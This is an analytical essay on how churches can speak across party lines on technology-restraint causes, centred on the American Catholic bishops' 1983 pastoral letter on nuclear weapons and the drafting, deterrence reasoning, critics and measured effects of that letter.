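# Religious institutions as cross-partisan voices on nuclear weapons and AI

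## How causes become tied to a party, and what churches bring to them

Churches routinely take part in public arguments about war, poverty and family life. They have sometimes also called for restraint with a powerful technology, addressing the whole public. The Catholic bishops of the United States did so in 1983 with a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons (a formal teaching document that bishops address to their faithful and often to everyone else). Pope Leo XIV has done so in his teaching on artificial intelligence (AI), as have American evangelicals (Protestants who stress conversion and biblical authority) in their own letters. Two other cases help in judging these: the Dutch churches' campaign against cruise missiles in the 1980s, and Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical (a papal letter of high teaching authority) on the environment. Researchers closely measured the encyclical's effect on American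 opinion.

All of these are technology-restraint causes, meaning campaigns to limit, slow, regulate or forbid the development or use of a technology. Such a campaign usually needs a law or a treaty, which in the United States usually requires votes from both parties. Its organizers therefore have good reason to look for speakers who are not identified with either party. Churches are an obvious choice, but whether they are a good one depends on how the public comes to associate causes with parties.

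### How a cause acquires a party

Party coding is the process by which the public comes to see a cause, or a speaker, as belonging to one political party. A new and trusted spokesman may still win a hearing on the other side for a cause that has been coded. But if the spokesman himself has been coded, every cause he takes up suffers, including those on which the parties have not yet taken sides. The American bishops faced this second problem in the years before their 1983 letter. *The Religious vote*, an article on the 1980 election, reports that critics widely accused them of tilting toward the Republican Gerald Ford in 1976 because of abortion, and that they deliberately kept quiet as a body in 1980.

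The standard account of how causes become tied to a party comes from the political scientist John Zaller, who set it out in a 1992 book and revised it twenty years later. Most people follow few issues closely, so many take the position of the political figures they trust most. A signal of this kind from a trusted leader is called an elite cue. The cues all point one way while leaders of both parties agree, but once the leaders divide, their followers divide after them.

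Abortion is the best-documented case. In Zaller's account (*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, 2012), activists moved first. Feminists won a place in the Democratic coalition and from 1976 could ensure that its presidential nominees favored abortion rights. Religious conservatives gained the same power over Republican presidential nominations in the 1980s and congressional ones in the 1990s. Voters received clear and opposite cues only after these changes. Zaller cites work by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels on a panel of Americans interviewed in 1982 and again in 1997. The correlation between a person's party and view of abortion rose from 0.07, which is close to no relation, to 0.22. Among the best-informed, it rose from 0.04 to 0.36.

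That last pair of figures contradicts the common intuition that party cues mostly sway people who know little. People have to hear a cue to follow it, and attentive people hear more of them. The content of the issue also seems to matter little. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem in December 2007, when a Republican president was running one, and Republicans were more likely to in December 2011, when a Democrat was. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) add that when leaders are divided, people also reason differently, relying more on party endorsements and less on the substance of arguments. If they are right, a moral argument has its best chance before the parties have split on the question, and its chances fall with each year after that.

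Zaller now thinks his book overstated the influence of leaders. Politicians often give the cues they expect voters to want. Partisans may repeat the party line to a pollster and then give it little weight when they vote. And some people care so much about one issue that they switch parties rather than change their minds, as happened with abortion. For a church, these corrections leave room for convictions that party leaders did not create, but they also suggest that a shift of a few points in a poll after a bishop speaks may not reflect strongly held opinions.

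### What a church can add, and what can go wrong

A large church has members in both parties, so a cue from its leaders reaches people who would never listen to the other party's politicians. A bishop also doesn't run for office or have a nominee to protect. He can discuss nuclear weapons or AI in terms of human dignity or the killing of innocents, and neither party invented those terms. Speaking in moral terms also matters for source credibility, the degree to which an audience trusts a speaker on a given subject. *Pope Francis as an influential leader?* (Ladini and Faggiana, 2024) cites earlier research in which religious authorities appear more credible when the moral side of an issue prevails. The same listener may trust a pope on what war does to civilians but not on how to verify an arms treaty.

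Parishes gather people weekly and let local clergy pass on the church's message, but attendance has fallen. Kellstedt and Guth (2014), in *Catholic Partisanship and the Presidential Vote in 2012*, put regular attendance among white Catholics at about 70 percent in the 1960s, 44 percent in the 1970s and less than a third in the early 2000s. Local clergy may also say something different from Rome, or nothing; Ladini and Faggiana point to American studies of bishops and priests who departed from the pope's public messages. Congregations also differ in how political they are. GetReligion, a website about religion in the news, reported that the National Congregations Study found white evangelical congregations to be the least politicized of five groups, which included Catholic parishes.

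A church's positions on other issues can also give partisans a reason to distrust it. Kellstedt and Guth describe how Republican strategists used abortion, stem-cell research and same-sex marriage as "wedge issues" to draw observant Catholics away from the Democrats. Yet since the early 1980s the Catholic hierarchy has preferred diplomacy and international institutions to military power, and it opposed the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which a Republican president began. This mixed record can be read as proof of independence, but it also lets partisans on each side justify distrusting the bishops when it suits them.

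A woman who votes Republican and goes to Mass every Sunday may support her party's president when he wants to build a new weapon, while her bishop calls for a halt. This conflict between her party and her church puts her under cross-pressure. She can change her opinion and favor the halt. She can discount the bishop's view by deciding that he doesn't understand the subject or is really a Democrat. Or she can ignore the message, which takes the least effort and may happen without any decision if her priest never mentions it. More drastically, people sometimes leave their party or church. Achen and Bartels found that people who had been Catholic in 1965 were more likely to have left the Church by 1982 if they favored abortion rights, although it is hard to know whether their views or their religious affiliation changed first.

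Ladini and Faggiana's experiment shows how much an endorsement's effect depends on whether people change their opinion or discount the speaker. In April and May 2020 they asked 4,601 Italians whether they favored a basic income for every worker. Half read that "some people" had proposed it, and half read that Pope Francis had, which he had just done. The share totally in favor was 26.0 percent with the pope's name and 20.9 percent without it. Total support, including people who were only somewhat in favor, was 70 percent against 68, so the pope's name seems mostly to have strengthened approval that already existed. On a four-point scale, his name raised support by 0.09 on average and by 0.21 among people who trusted him most, but lowered it by 0.17 among those who did not trust him at all. The effect was also weaker further to the political right. It was not clearly larger among practicing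 Catholics than among people with no religion, which suggests that trust in Francis mattered more than membership in his Church.

Francis was unusually popular in Italy, and the question named no politician on the other side, so a papal cue would probably be less effective in an American debate. Still, the backlash among the distrustful is the important result, because an average can hide it. Suppose 30 of 100 Catholic Republicans and 60 of 100 Catholic Democrats favor a halt to the weapon. Average support is 45 percent, and the gap between the parties is 30 points. After the bishops speak, 15 more Democrats favor the halt and 5 Republicans turn against it. Average support rises to 50 percent, but the gap grows to 50 points. If 15 Republicans and 5 Democrats had come to favor the halt instead, average support would be 55 percent and the gap 20 points.

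### Who can speak for whom

"The Church" and "evangelicals" are loose terms for groups with very different structures of authority. A pope teaches the whole Catholic Church, and each bishop teaches his own diocese. The authority of a national bishops' conference, which sits between them, was disputed for years, including in 1983, until John Paul II (1998) settled the rule in *Apostolos Suos*. A doctrinal declaration counts as authentic teaching of the conference only if the bishops approve it unanimously, or if at least two-thirds of the voting members approve it and the Vatican then formally consents. Catholics must then receive it with "religious respect", though it still ranks below teaching by the universal Church. No committee of the conference can teach with this authority. The Los Angeles Times' *Pope Issues Edict Limiting Power of Bishops Conferences* (1998) concluded that Catholics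 need not follow a pronouncement that lacks both unanimity and papal approval. A cross-pressured Catholic therefore has respectable grounds for setting aside a letter from a bishops' committee to Congress.

Evangelicals have no single governing body. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, holds an annual meeting at which delegates, called messengers, vote on resolutions. The convention's *Resolutions* describes a resolution as an expression of opinion or concern that directs no one to do anything. The Kentucky Baptist Convention explains that no denominational body tells a local church what to do, and The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, cites a Baptist leader's view that a resolution represents only the messengers who were there. An evangelical letter on AI therefore carries little more than the personal credibility of the people who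 sign it. This is less of a handicap than it sounds, because the Italian experiment suggests that formal membership does little to persuade people anyway, and Republicans may find it harder to discount a signatory they already know as one of their own than a bishop.

### The party leanings of Catholics and white evangelicals

Around 1980, Catholics and evangelicals each had many members in both parties. Burge (2019) analyzed the General Social Survey and found that Catholics were the largest religious group among Democrats in 1978, followed by evangelicals at 22.4 percent. In a Gallup poll reported in Christianity Today's *Who and Where Are the Evangelicals?* (1979), Democrats outnumbered Republicans among evangelicals by more than three to two, though the sample included Black evangelicals. White evangelicals were already shifting toward the Republicans, but unevenly. They were voting heavily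 for Ronald Reagan, yet in Christianity Today's *A Study Finds No Connection between Christian Beliefs and Political Party Affiliation* (1984), 48 percent of them were registered Democrats and 37 percent registered Republicans. PRRI's *Unpacking the White Christian Vote* shows that half of white evangelicals voted for Democrats for the House of Representatives in 1980.

The table gives each group's lead for one party in percentage points, counting both people who identify with a party and people who lean toward it. The 1988 figures come from a Gallup survey in Crisis Magazine's *The Democrats' Secret Weapon*, and the 2024 figures come from the Pew Research Center, which counted only registered voters.

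| Year | White Catholics | Evangelicals (Black Protestants excluded) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Democratic by 54 | Democratic by 22 | Kellstedt and Guth |
| 1984 | Democratic by 16 | Republican by 9 | Kellstedt and Guth |
| 1988 | Democratic by 16 | Republican by 11 | Crisis Magazine |
| 2012 | Republican by 1 | Republican by 36 | Kellstedt and Guth |
| 2024 | 61% Republican (Democratic share not given) | Republican by 71 (85% to 14%) | Pew Research Center |

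Catholics as a whole remain close to evenly split between the parties. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) reports a Pew sample of Catholic adults in which 51 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic and 45 percent were Republicans or leaned Republican. Leo's ratings had slipped more among the Republican group. In 2024, Pew had found a modest Republican lead among registered Catholic voters, about half to 44 percent. The two surveys do not establish a swing toward the Democrats, because one covers adults and the other registered voters.

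This balance is less useful to a bishop than it looks, because it comes largely from different groups of Catholics leaning in opposite directions. In Pew's 2024 figures, six in ten white Catholic voters favored the Republicans and six in ten Hispanic Catholic voters favored the Democrats. Before the 1970s, the Catholics who went to church most were the most Democratic. Now 61 percent of Catholic voters who attend at least monthly favor the Republicans, compared with 47 percent of those who attend less. A sermon that asks for restraint on a technology therefore reaches a more Republican audience than Catholics as a whole. If Democrats have taken up the cause, churchgoers are the Catholics most likely to face a conflict between their church and their party, and they are also the people the cause's organizers most need.

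White evangelical leaders, by contrast, can hardly claim to speak for both parties, since their people are so largely Republican. But they can bring a cause into that party from the inside. The history of white Christians' move toward the Republicans is still a caution, because party loyalties can change a lot while people stay in the same religion. Burge, in *White America's Republican Drift*, attributes the move mainly to people changing their minds and only secondarily to new generations replacing old ones. Among those born in the early 1940s, a bare majority were Republican in 2008 and about 70 percent were in 2024.

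### Four questions for every case

To judge whether a church has kept a cause from becoming tied to one party, one has to know who heard its message and whose views changed. A document that gets wide newspaper coverage may never reach parishioners, and people who have not heard of it cannot have changed their minds because of it. Measuring the change takes either surveys from before and after the message or an experiment, with separate figures for each party. Those figures show whether the gap between the parties narrowed, held or widened as average support rose.

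Another question is which politicians took a position against most of their own party. A cause starts to become tied to a party when leaders divide over it, so a senator who breaks with his party adds a vote and also shows the voters who trust him that their side can support the cause too. A bishop who wins over such a senator may achieve more than one who shifts his own parishioners' opinions by a few points.

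## The American Catholic bishops' 1983 letter on nuclear weapons

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops adopted *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter on war and nuclear weapons, at a meeting in Chicago on 3 May 1983. The bishops rejected any attack on cities and any first use of nuclear weapons. They accepted deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, but only temporarily and on conditions that the Reagan administration's plans did not obviously meet. They had worked on the text for nearly two years, largely in public, and the White House argued against them for much of that time. The way they wrote the letter determined which parts a Catholic Republican had to accept and which she could set aside.

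### The teaching the bishops inherited

By 1983, popes had been writing about nuclear war for three decades. In 1954, Pius XII forbade the use of atomic weapons where their effects escaped human control, but he did not rule them out altogether. John XXIII went further in his 1963 encyclical *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), issued after the Cuban missile crisis. He called for an end to the arms race, equal and simultaneous cuts in stockpiles, a ban on nuclear weapons, and eventually a general disarmament agreement with an effective method of control. He did not ask either side to disarm alone, and neither did the American bishops later.

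The letter's central prohibition came from the Second Vatican Council, the 1962–65 assembly of the world's Catholic bishops. The council condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities, or wide areas with their people, as "a crime against God and man himself". It left open whether a government may threaten such an act to prevent a war. It noted that many people saw deterrence as the best available way to keep "peace of a sort", but denied that an arms race could lead to real peace.

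The American bishops took up this open question in 1976 in *To Live in Christ Jesus*, a pastoral letter that called it wrong to attack civilian populations and also wrong to threaten to attack them as part of a strategy of deterrence. This follows from an old principle in Catholic ethics that a person may not intend what he may not do. Under that principle, the American arsenal was immoral if its missiles were aimed at Soviet cities. Cardinal John Krol of Philadelphia stopped short of condemning the arsenal in 1979, when he testified to the Senate on the bishops' behalf in favor of SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range weapons. He ruled out using nuclear weapons, but he was willing to tolerate their possession while governments negotiated reductions, with the goal of ending deterrence itself.

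In a June 1982 message to a United Nations session on disarmament, Pope John Paul II wrote that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided that it was a step toward progressive disarmament and not an end in itself. He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, since it always carried a real danger of explosion. The American bishops, who were already working on their letter, could hardly condemn deterrence outright when the pope had just accepted it, but he had not said whether American deterrence policy met his conditions.

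### Two years, three drafts

The bishops commissioned the letter in November 1980, the month Ronald Reagan won the presidency. Ostling, in *Bishops and the Bomb*, a report for Time magazine two years later, wrote that Reagan's campaign rhetoric had alarmed many of them. A letter begun then could easily look like a partisan attack on Reagan. Archbishop John Roach, who led the bishops' conference, chose a drafting committee that would be hard to dismiss as partisan.

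Joseph Bernardin, archbishop of Cincinnati and from 1982 of Chicago, chaired the committee. Other bishops respected him for finding compromises. Thomas Gumbleton of Detroit led Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement with pacifist leanings to which 57 American bishops belonged. John O'Connor, who ran the Church's ministry to the armed forces, was the committee's hawk. Daniel Reilly and George Fulcher were moderates. The committee's top adviser was J. Bryan Hehir, a priest who had studied under Henry Kissinger and who headed the conference's office for international affairs. Conservatives complained that Hehir and his colleagues in Washington tilted the bishops' documents to the left, a charge Bernardin called demeaning.

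From July 1981 the committee held 14 hearings and heard 36 witnesses. They included Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his Democratic predecessor, Harold Brown, as well as theologians, physicians, Bible scholars and peace protesters. An official record in the Reagan Library's *American Bishops on Nuclear Policy, 1982-1983 (3)* (2021) covers the committee's meeting on 13 May 1982 with Eugene Rostow, director of the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Rostow told the bishops that American nuclear weapons existed only for self-defense and that the greatest danger was Soviet blackmail with land-based missiles. Bernardin asked why the administration opposed SALT II, and Rostow replied that the treaty would not correct the imbalance in those missiles. Fulcher then asked, if meaningful negotiations required parity and parity would take years, how serious the Soviets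 would be in the meantime. Rostow answered that the United States wanted equality in deterrent power and was therefore justified in asking the Soviets to give up more.

The first draft leaked in June 1982. It allowed nuclear retaliation, though only against military targets, and was otherwise dovish enough to worry the White House. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to fellow Catholics asking them to press the administration's views on the bishops. When Clare Boothe Luce, a prominent Catholic and former ambassador, asked for comments on the draft, National Security Council staff prepared a reply for Clark to sign (*Letter to Clare Boothe Luce Commenting on Draft Pastoral Letter on Peace*, memo of 29 July 1982). Weinberger sent Bernardin a statement in September. In October, Vernon Walters, a retired general, went to Rome to brief the pope.

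Individual bishops also drew official attention. In March 1982, Archbishop James Hickey of Washington supported the nuclear freeze, the proposal that both superpowers halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. That June he sent his own letter on the subject to Catholics in the capital, many of whom worked for the government. An official at Rostow's agency analyzed the letter in a memo now in the Reagan Library, complaining that Hickey offered no alternative to deterrence and that his materials identified the political leaning of outside groups only when the groups were conservative. The official also argued that the bishops should back the administration's proposals for reductions, because they wanted to end the threat of mutual destruction and a freeze would, in his view, perpetuate it. The memo treats Hickey as both a partisan opponent and a possible ally, and both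 attitudes recur in the administration's later dealings with the conference.

In November 1982, 276 bishops debated the second draft in Washington in front of television cameras. The committee had already removed the passage permitting limited retaliation because its members had concluded that any nuclear exchange would grow into all-out war. When reporters questioned him, Bernardin admitted that the text was now ambiguous on whether any use of nuclear weapons could be moral. Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York asked for more realism about Communism and warned that the subject could seriously divide Church and nation. Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans wanted to scrap the document. Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle, who was withholding half his income tax to protest military spending, favored unilateral disarmament. During the meeting, Clark published an open letter. He professed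 agreement with the pope but objected that the draft ignored American offers of steep arms reductions. Only four bishops voted against reconvening in Chicago the following May to finish the text.

Clark wrote to Bernardin again on 15 January 1983, this time about targeting. Three days later, the Americans began a two-day consultation at the Vatican with representatives of the European bishops' conferences. Some of the Europeans came from countries that relied on American nuclear weapons, and Ostling had found bishops in Western Europe somewhat worried that the Americans were drifting left. According to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*, the pope made several recommendations to the committee that month, including that it separate official Church teaching from its practical application and note that the Soviet Union did not accept the Church's moral authority.

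The third draft went out in April. Time's *Roman Catholic leaders again criticize U.S. nuclear arms policy* found that it met some criticisms from American conservatives and from Catholics abroad but was still a sweeping critique of American strategy. The committee attracted particular notice by changing the bishops' earlier call to "halt" the development of nuclear weapons to a call to "curb" it. An administration that was planning new missiles could claim to favor a curb, since almost any limit would count as one, but not a halt. In Chicago the bishops put "halt" back and then adopted the letter by 238 votes to 9. The United States Catholic Conference (1983), their civic agency, had to print it five times between July and December.

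Ostling judged in November 1982 that the White House campaign had changed neither the bishops' minds nor the pope's. The administration eventually won minor concessions. Christianity Today credited officials with two revisions, in which the bishops acknowledged the administration's interest in arms control and recorded its opposition to targeting civilian populations. Both revisions concerned the letter's description of American policy, and the bishops' judgement of that policy barely changed. A retrospective in Crisis Magazine, a conservative Catholic journal, agreed seven years later that the drafting changes had left the letter's underlying intention untouched.

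### When nuclear weapons may be used

The bishops reasoned from the just-war tradition, a body of Christian thought going back to Augustine in the fifth century. It begins from a presumption against war and sets conditions for overriding it. A government must have a just cause, competent authority, a right intention and a reasonable hope of success, and it must have exhausted peaceful alternatives. The rights at stake must be serious enough to justify killing, and the expected good must be in proportion to the damage. Further tests apply to the fighting itself, and the bishops' argument about nuclear weapons depends on two of them. Discrimination forbids direct attacks on noncombatants, among whom the bishops included farmers, schoolchildren, hospital patients and the average industrial worker. Proportionality forbids harm out of scale with the good that an attack can achieve, even if the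 harm is unintended.

The bishops' firmest conclusion, drawn from the principle of discrimination, was that no one may use nuclear weapons to destroy cities or other mainly civilian targets. They wrote that this holds even after an enemy has destroyed American cities, because the people who would die in retaliation did not order the first attack. They told Christians to refuse any order deliberately aimed at killing non-combatants, which a Catholic officer in a missile silo could take as a direct instruction.

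The bishops rejected first use because they judged the risk of escalation too great. The NATO alliance had long kept open the option of answering a conventional Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons, perhaps small ones fired only at military targets. Such an attack would not necessarily violate the principle of discrimination, but the bishops objected that it would probably not stay small. Expert witnesses had told them that commanders in battle would be unlikely to keep control, that the number of weapons would rise quickly and that the targets would spread. Since nobody could exclude this, and the result would be appalling, they held that starting a nuclear war on any scale was unjustifiable. They urged NATO to move rapidly toward a policy of "no first use", while conceding that it would need time to build an adequate alternative defense. They also reluctantly acknowledged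 that stronger conventional forces might be justified as part of this change. Their position was not pacifist, and it answered some of the worries of Catholics in Western Europe.

That left retaliation limited to military targets, which the bishops questioned but did not rule on. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening once missiles had landed, whether they could make precise decisions under such stress, whether commanders could go on choosing targets carefully, and what would prevent computer errors. They also asked whether the dead would not still number in the millions, and how limited radiation and famine would be. The bishops wrote that they would remain highly skeptical until someone answered these questions, and that the burden of proof lay with those who believed a nuclear war could be kept within limits. This was a shrewd way for non-experts to enter a technical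 dispute, because they did not need to prove that escalation was certain. They only needed to show that their opponents could not rule it out and that the stakes were too high for a guess.

### Deterrence on conditions

A country that is hardly ever permitted to use its nuclear weapons may still want to keep them to deter attack. The 1976 principle complicated this, because it forbade threatening to do what one is not permitted to do. The committee therefore had to establish what American missiles were aimed at. In his January letter, Clark gave the official answer that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such". It did hold at risk the Soviet armed forces and the industry that sustained them, and it would not treat cities as sanctuaries for either.

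The National Conference of Catholic Bishops accepted that aiming at military targets rather than civilians satisfied discrimination, at least in principle. But the bishops had learned that the American war plan identified 60 military targets within Moscow and 40,000 in the Soviet Union as a whole. Administration officials had admitted to them that, in a substantial exchange, deaths from attacks on military targets would be almost indistinguishable from deaths in attacks on cities. The bishops concluded that such strikes could be disproportionate, and therefore immoral, even though the killing of civilians was unintended. They added that it would be perverse to excuse the "indirect" killing of a million people because they happened to live near a significant target.

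They nevertheless declined to condemn deterrence, and gave it what they called a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". There were three conditions.

- Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Planning for long nuclear wars, or for "prevailing" in one, goes beyond that purpose.
- A government may keep enough weapons to deter an attack, and may not seek superiority.
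- Deterrence must serve as a step toward disarmament. Each new weapon or change of doctrine has to be judged by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

The bishops opposed weapons that were vulnerable to attack but could quickly destroy the other side's missiles, because a government in a crisis would be tempted to fire them first. They named no such weapons in the body of the letter, but added in a note that several experts would include the MX and Pershing II missiles, which the administration was then preparing to deploy. The bishops also opposed anything that blurred the line between nuclear and conventional arms. Their recommendations included a complete ban on nuclear tests, the removal of short-range nuclear weapons, and tighter command and control to prevent unauthorized launches.

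The bishops' argument leaves open, probably on purpose, whether every use of nuclear weapons is wrong. If every use is wrong, and one may not intend a wrong, then keeping the weapons ready for use seems wrong too, but the pope had just said otherwise. Permitting some uses would imply that a nuclear war could stay limited, which the bishops doubted. They settled on "profound skepticism" about any use, which stops short of a prohibition. Critics to their right and left both attacked this point.

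### Which claims were binding

The bishops warned at the outset that not everything in the letter carried the same authority. Universally binding moral principles, such as the immunity of non-combatants, carried the most. The letter also restated the teaching of recent popes and the Second Vatican Council. The rest consisted of prudential judgements, which apply moral principles to particular facts and on which Catholics may disagree in good conscience. The bishops gave their treatment of no first use as an example. Such judgements were "not binding in conscience", but Catholics were to consider them seriously when forming their own views.

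The pope had asked in January for such a distinction to be made clear, but the idea was not new to the Americans. Ostling had already noted that the second draft invited Catholics to weigh the bishops' conclusions, whereas older documents would have told them to obey. After the vote in Chicago, the Jesuit magazine America (1983) said in a 21 May editorial that the bishops were writing for both Catholics who wanted moral guidance and citizens of any faith with a stake in the debate. It added that the distinctions might puzzle Catholics used to more dogmatic bishops.

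The ranking also had a political effect. Administration officials said that they agreed with the letter's central binding rule against deliberately attacking civilians. They disagreed with the bishops most openly over no first use, new missiles and the halt, where the bishops had classed their own view as prudential. A Catholic who worked for Weinberger could reject every policy recommendation that embarrassed his employer and remain in good standing with the Church, so long as he had thought about it seriously. Democrats could quote the same recommendations without claiming that the Church required them. This made the letter easier for both parties to accept, but it also gave anyone with conflicting loyalties an honorable way to ignore the parts most likely to change a vote.

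Bishops who spoke out against both abortion and nuclear war were also hard to place in either party, though easy to quote selectively. At the November 1982 meeting, according to Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* (1982), Roach called the nuclear question and abortion inseparable. Bernardin argued that someone who opposes abortion as the unjust taking of human life cannot remain indifferent to nuclear war. By 1983 abortion was drawing religious conservatives toward the Republicans, while criticism of the administration's nuclear policy came mainly from the Democratic side.

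### Objections from right and left

Michael Novak, a Catholic philosopher at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, became the letter's best-known critic. His reply began in January 1982 with a small group of lay people and clergy who thought it better to write a positive document than only to criticize. They sent drafts to more than 200 people for comment, according to Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*. The resulting document, Novak's *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age*, appeared in March 1983. The Kirk Center notes that National Review gave it an entire issue in early April, a month before the Chicago vote. Conservative Catholics therefore had a religious argument for the administration's side before the bishops finished their letter.

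Novak defended deterrence on the grounds that a government keeps its weapons ready so that nobody will use them, and that this readiness protects innocent people from attack and conquest. Not every Catholic was convinced. *We Won't Because We Will*, a review in Crisis Magazine, praised his presentation as temperate and lucid but compared his argument to a first-class lawyer's defense of a bad case. Novak's stronger complaint, which others shared, was about the letter's effect. William O'Brien, a political scientist at Georgetown University, pointed out that deterrence works only if the adversary believes the threat. On this view, bishops who rule out one use of the weapons after another make an attack a little more likely, however good their intentions.

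Edward Rowny, the Catholic general who led the American side in the talks on long-range weapons, made a more technical version of the argument in a statement among the Reagan Library papers. He argued that if the United States kept only a minimal force, it could feasibly strike only Soviet cities after a Soviet first strike. The president would then have to choose between surrendering and slaughtering civilians, which the council had condemned. Rowny thought accurate missiles aimed at military targets would spare him that choice. This was a serious problem for the bishops, because their preference for "sufficiency" could push planners toward the targets the bishops most wanted to protect. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops conceded that aiming at military targets was better for protecting civilians. But they answered that missiles able to destroy an enemy's missiles also give him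 a reason to fire first in a crisis, and that many "discriminating" weapons used together would still kill enormous numbers of people. Neither side could eliminate the danger the other had raised, and moral theology doesn't settle whether to fear a Soviet bluff more than a panicked first strike.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, proposed an answer to the argument about credibility in "The Bishops and the Bomb", his review of the letter in the New York Review of Books of 16 June 1983. He argued that large arsenals able to survive an attack deter simply by existing, because no one can know what would happen once a nuclear war began. He called this "existential" deterrence and thought that declared plans and threats added little to it. If Bundy was right, the bishops could reject war-fighting plans and decline to approve any particular use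 of nuclear weapons without making the Soviets noticeably bolder. Bundy was not neutral, since he had co-written a 1982 Foreign Affairs article questioning NATO's reliance on first use, which the bishops cited. But his support did show that their position had respectable backing among people who had run American nuclear policy.

Other conservatives objected to the bishops' taking up the subject at all. Novak accused them of hubris. Quentin Quade of Marquette University read the Second Vatican Council as assigning principles to the clergy and their application to lay people. Robert Spaeth, a Catholic dean in Minnesota, told Ostling that he deferred on papal infallibility, "but if a bishop tells me the MX missile is bad, that's my field". Even one of the bishops, Edward O'Rourke of Peoria, doubted that they could tell a president how to escape the danger. Bernardin replied that newspaper editors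 also write about weapons without being experts, after studying the question and consulting people who are. He had a fair case, since the bishops had heard 36 witnesses, and they had already conceded part of the objection by ranking their claims. The complaint was still politically useful because it let a Catholic respect his bishop while dismissing the bishop's views on missiles.

Hannan objected to the principle itself. He told his colleagues that if such arguments had prevailed in the Second World War, the Allies would never have attacked German cities and the Nazis would have won. The bishops accepted more of his premise than he may have expected. They recalled the incendiary bombings of that war with horror and asked Americans to express profound sorrow for the atomic bombing of 1945. They did not discuss whether the Allies could have won without such attacks.

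Catholic pacifists believed that the letter tolerated an immoral threat. They could cite the bishops' own 1976 statement, and they had allies within the conference. The bishops set out this case respectfully in the letter. Its proponents pointed out that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament, and feared that governments would use even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons. The bishops replied that a total condemnation would require highly technical judgements about hypothetical events, and that they had not reached that conclusion. This reply answers the argument that deterrence is too dangerous, but it is much weaker against the claim that the threat is wrong in itself. On that claim, the bishops relied on the government's assurances about targeting, while admitting that those assurances did not resolve the problem of mass civilian deaths. They also set no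 deadline for progress toward disarmament, so their acceptance could continue as long as negotiators kept meeting, though they did return to the subject in a follow-up statement in June 1988. Bullert (1989), in *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, attacked that statement from the opposite side to the pacifists, as "moral disarmament".

### How close the letter came to the freeze

The bishops' first recommendation was for agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons systems. Readers in 1983 would have recognized the language from the freeze resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, had introduced in March 1982, which named the same three activities. The table compares the resolution's wording, as Hickey's diocesan newspaper reported it, with the letter's.

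| | Freeze resolution, March 1982 | Bishops' letter, May 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Testing, production and further deployment of warheads, missiles and other delivery systems | Testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons systems |
| Who stops | United States and Soviet Union, mutually and verifiably | Both superpowers, by bilateral and verifiable agreement |
| When | The two governments decide when and how | Immediate agreements |
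| What follows | Major reductions, by annual percentages or equally effective means | Deep cuts in both arsenals |
| Priority | Weapons that would make a freeze harder to achieve | Weapons with destabilizing characteristics |

The main difference is that the resolution would also have stopped both countries from adding weapons of types they already had, which the bishops' call for a halt to "new" weapons does not clearly cover. The proposals are otherwise nearly the same, though the bishops went further by opposing first use. They were also close to the administration's stated aims on deep cuts. They mentioned its proposals in the Geneva talks and hoped it would pursue them in a way that achieved real reductions. Reagan's officials wanted cuts without a halt because they believed a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage.

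The bishops did not endorse the freeze by name. In the summary, they wrote that their recommendation was "not to be identified with any specific political initiative". They explained in a note that they had chosen their own language so that others would not identify them with a specific initiative or use their words against one. Hickey, Roach, Krol and Bernardin had all supported a freeze before the committee published its text.

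The distinction was subtle, and the public could easily miss it. Six months before the Chicago vote, Ostling had already told Time's readers that the bishops had called for a nuclear freeze.

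## What the 1983 letter changed among Catholics and in Congress

The bishops' conference did not measure how its letter affected Catholic opinion. Three years after the vote in Chicago, one of its officials wrote that nobody had yet done so. In *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, Kenneth Wald (1992) had to rely on polls designed for other purposes. He concluded that Catholics' reaction against military spending was "sharp but short-lived".

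### The rise in opposition to military spending

Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, made the strongest claim for the letter's influence in the National Catholic Reporter in April 1985. He used the General Social Survey, for which the research center NORC interviews about 1,500 American adults in person. One question is whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". Greeley found that opposition to this spending rose by about 20 points among Catholics between the 1983 and 1984 surveys.

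The survey dates suit Greeley's argument, because NORC interviewed people around February of 1983 and 1984, shortly before the bishops adopted the letter and about nine months after. But the bishops had already debated their second draft in front of television cameras in November 1982. If the drafts had changed some minds before the 1983 survey, Greeley's comparison would miss that part of the effect.

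Support for military spending was also falling among Americans in general. Davis and Sheatsley (1985), in *Americans View The Military*, reported that the share of the public who said military spending was "too much" rose from 32 percent in 1982 to 34 percent in 1983 and 38 percent in 1984. The share who said "too little" fell from 31 to 26 to 19 percent. They attributed the decline to worries about the federal deficit and spending priorities. They saw no broad swing toward pacifism, since confidence in military leaders had risen over the same period.

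These national figures allow only a rough check on Greeley, because the one for 1984 combines several wordings of the question. Catholics made up about a quarter of the people interviewed, so a 20-point rise among them would have lifted the national figure by about 5 points. It rose by 4, which would leave no increase among everyone else. Either Catholics accounted for the whole national change or the 20-point figure is somewhat too high.

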